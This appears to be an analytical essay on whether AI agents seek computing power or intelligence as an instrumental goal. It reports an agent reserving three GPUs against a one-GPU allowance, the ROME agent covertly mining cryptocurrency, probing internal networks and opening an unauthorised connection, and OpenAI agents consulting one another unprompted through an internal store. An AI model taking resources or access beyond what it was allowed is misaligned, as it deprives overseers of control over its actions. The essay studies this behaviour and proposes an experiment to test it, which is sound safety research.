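Agents have also taken computing resources when nobody had set out to tempt them, sometimes by mistake. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), an agent was allowed to use one GPU, for a total of just under 12 GPU-hours, to train a model for a customer's database. It reserved three GPUs every time. Its planning component had never requested the extra two, and neither its plan nor its final check accounted for them, though the reservations alone might have suggested hoarding. Three GPUs would use up the allowance in about four hours instead of twelve, so the agent gained no computing power overall, and it left part of the allowance unused.

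The ROME incident is harder to explain as a slip. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning to write software and carry out other tasks. A firewall flagged the team's training servers for probing internal networks and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and the team's records showed that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

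No one had instructed the agent to do any of this, and according to the team's report, the tasks didn't require it. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to the long-standing warning that powerful AI systems will share certain instrumental goals whatever their mission.

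The connection is partly reasonable, because money is useful for almost any goal, but nobody has identified a further goal that the mining served. The report doesn't describe a plan to spend the money, and mined coins would not obviously help a program pass the tests that checked its coding tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that reinforcement learning led ROME to treat mining as a way to earn a higher score, which is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the tasks didn't require mining. The article also says that the trigger is unclear and that ROME may have learned from material about automated mining. If it had, ROME may have been repeating a familiar use of GPUs, much as Tegmark's sheep-rescuing program repeated moves that had worked. The report gives no figure for how often the mining occurred, so frequency can't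 help decide between these explanations.

ROME is an especially poor example of an agent seeking intelligence. Mining cryptocurrency uses computing power to earn money, not to help the agent think. The GPUs it used were meant for training, so the mining took capacity away from the process that was making ROME more capable. An agent that wanted to become more intelligent, and understood that training was making it so, would not have diverted the GPUs.

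Wider collections of incidents record agents sometimes exceeding their instructions, but they aren't designed to show why. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It grades them by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, but doesn't sort them by what the agent stood to gain, so the total can't be used as a count of attempts to get more computing power. It can't be used to estimate a rate either, because METR chose some of the cases because they were interesting and took most of the others from what companies had published.

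In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six kinds of misbehaviour by its agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes none of them as an attempt to obtain computing power. One case is still closer to the drive than ROME's mining. Several agents turned an internal store of software into a message board, where they posted progress reports and asked one another for help. One agent read that others had found a task impossible and treated this as "significant evidence" about its own answer.

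The agents consulted one another without being told to, apparently to get on with their assigned work. Each could then draw on the others' thinking as well as its own, so in a limited sense they sought cognitive help as a means to something else. This gave them more information but did not improve their own ability to think. The information could also mislead them, because if ten agents have all read the same note, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

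Researchers could test the drive itself by adapting the workplace experiment. An agent with a long and difficult job might find a setting that switches it to a stronger model, and a policy on whether it may use the setting. The stronger model would help with the job in some runs and make no difference in others. If agents that understood the setting switched mainly when the upgrade would help, they would be seeking intelligence as a means, rather than out of habit or for its own sake.
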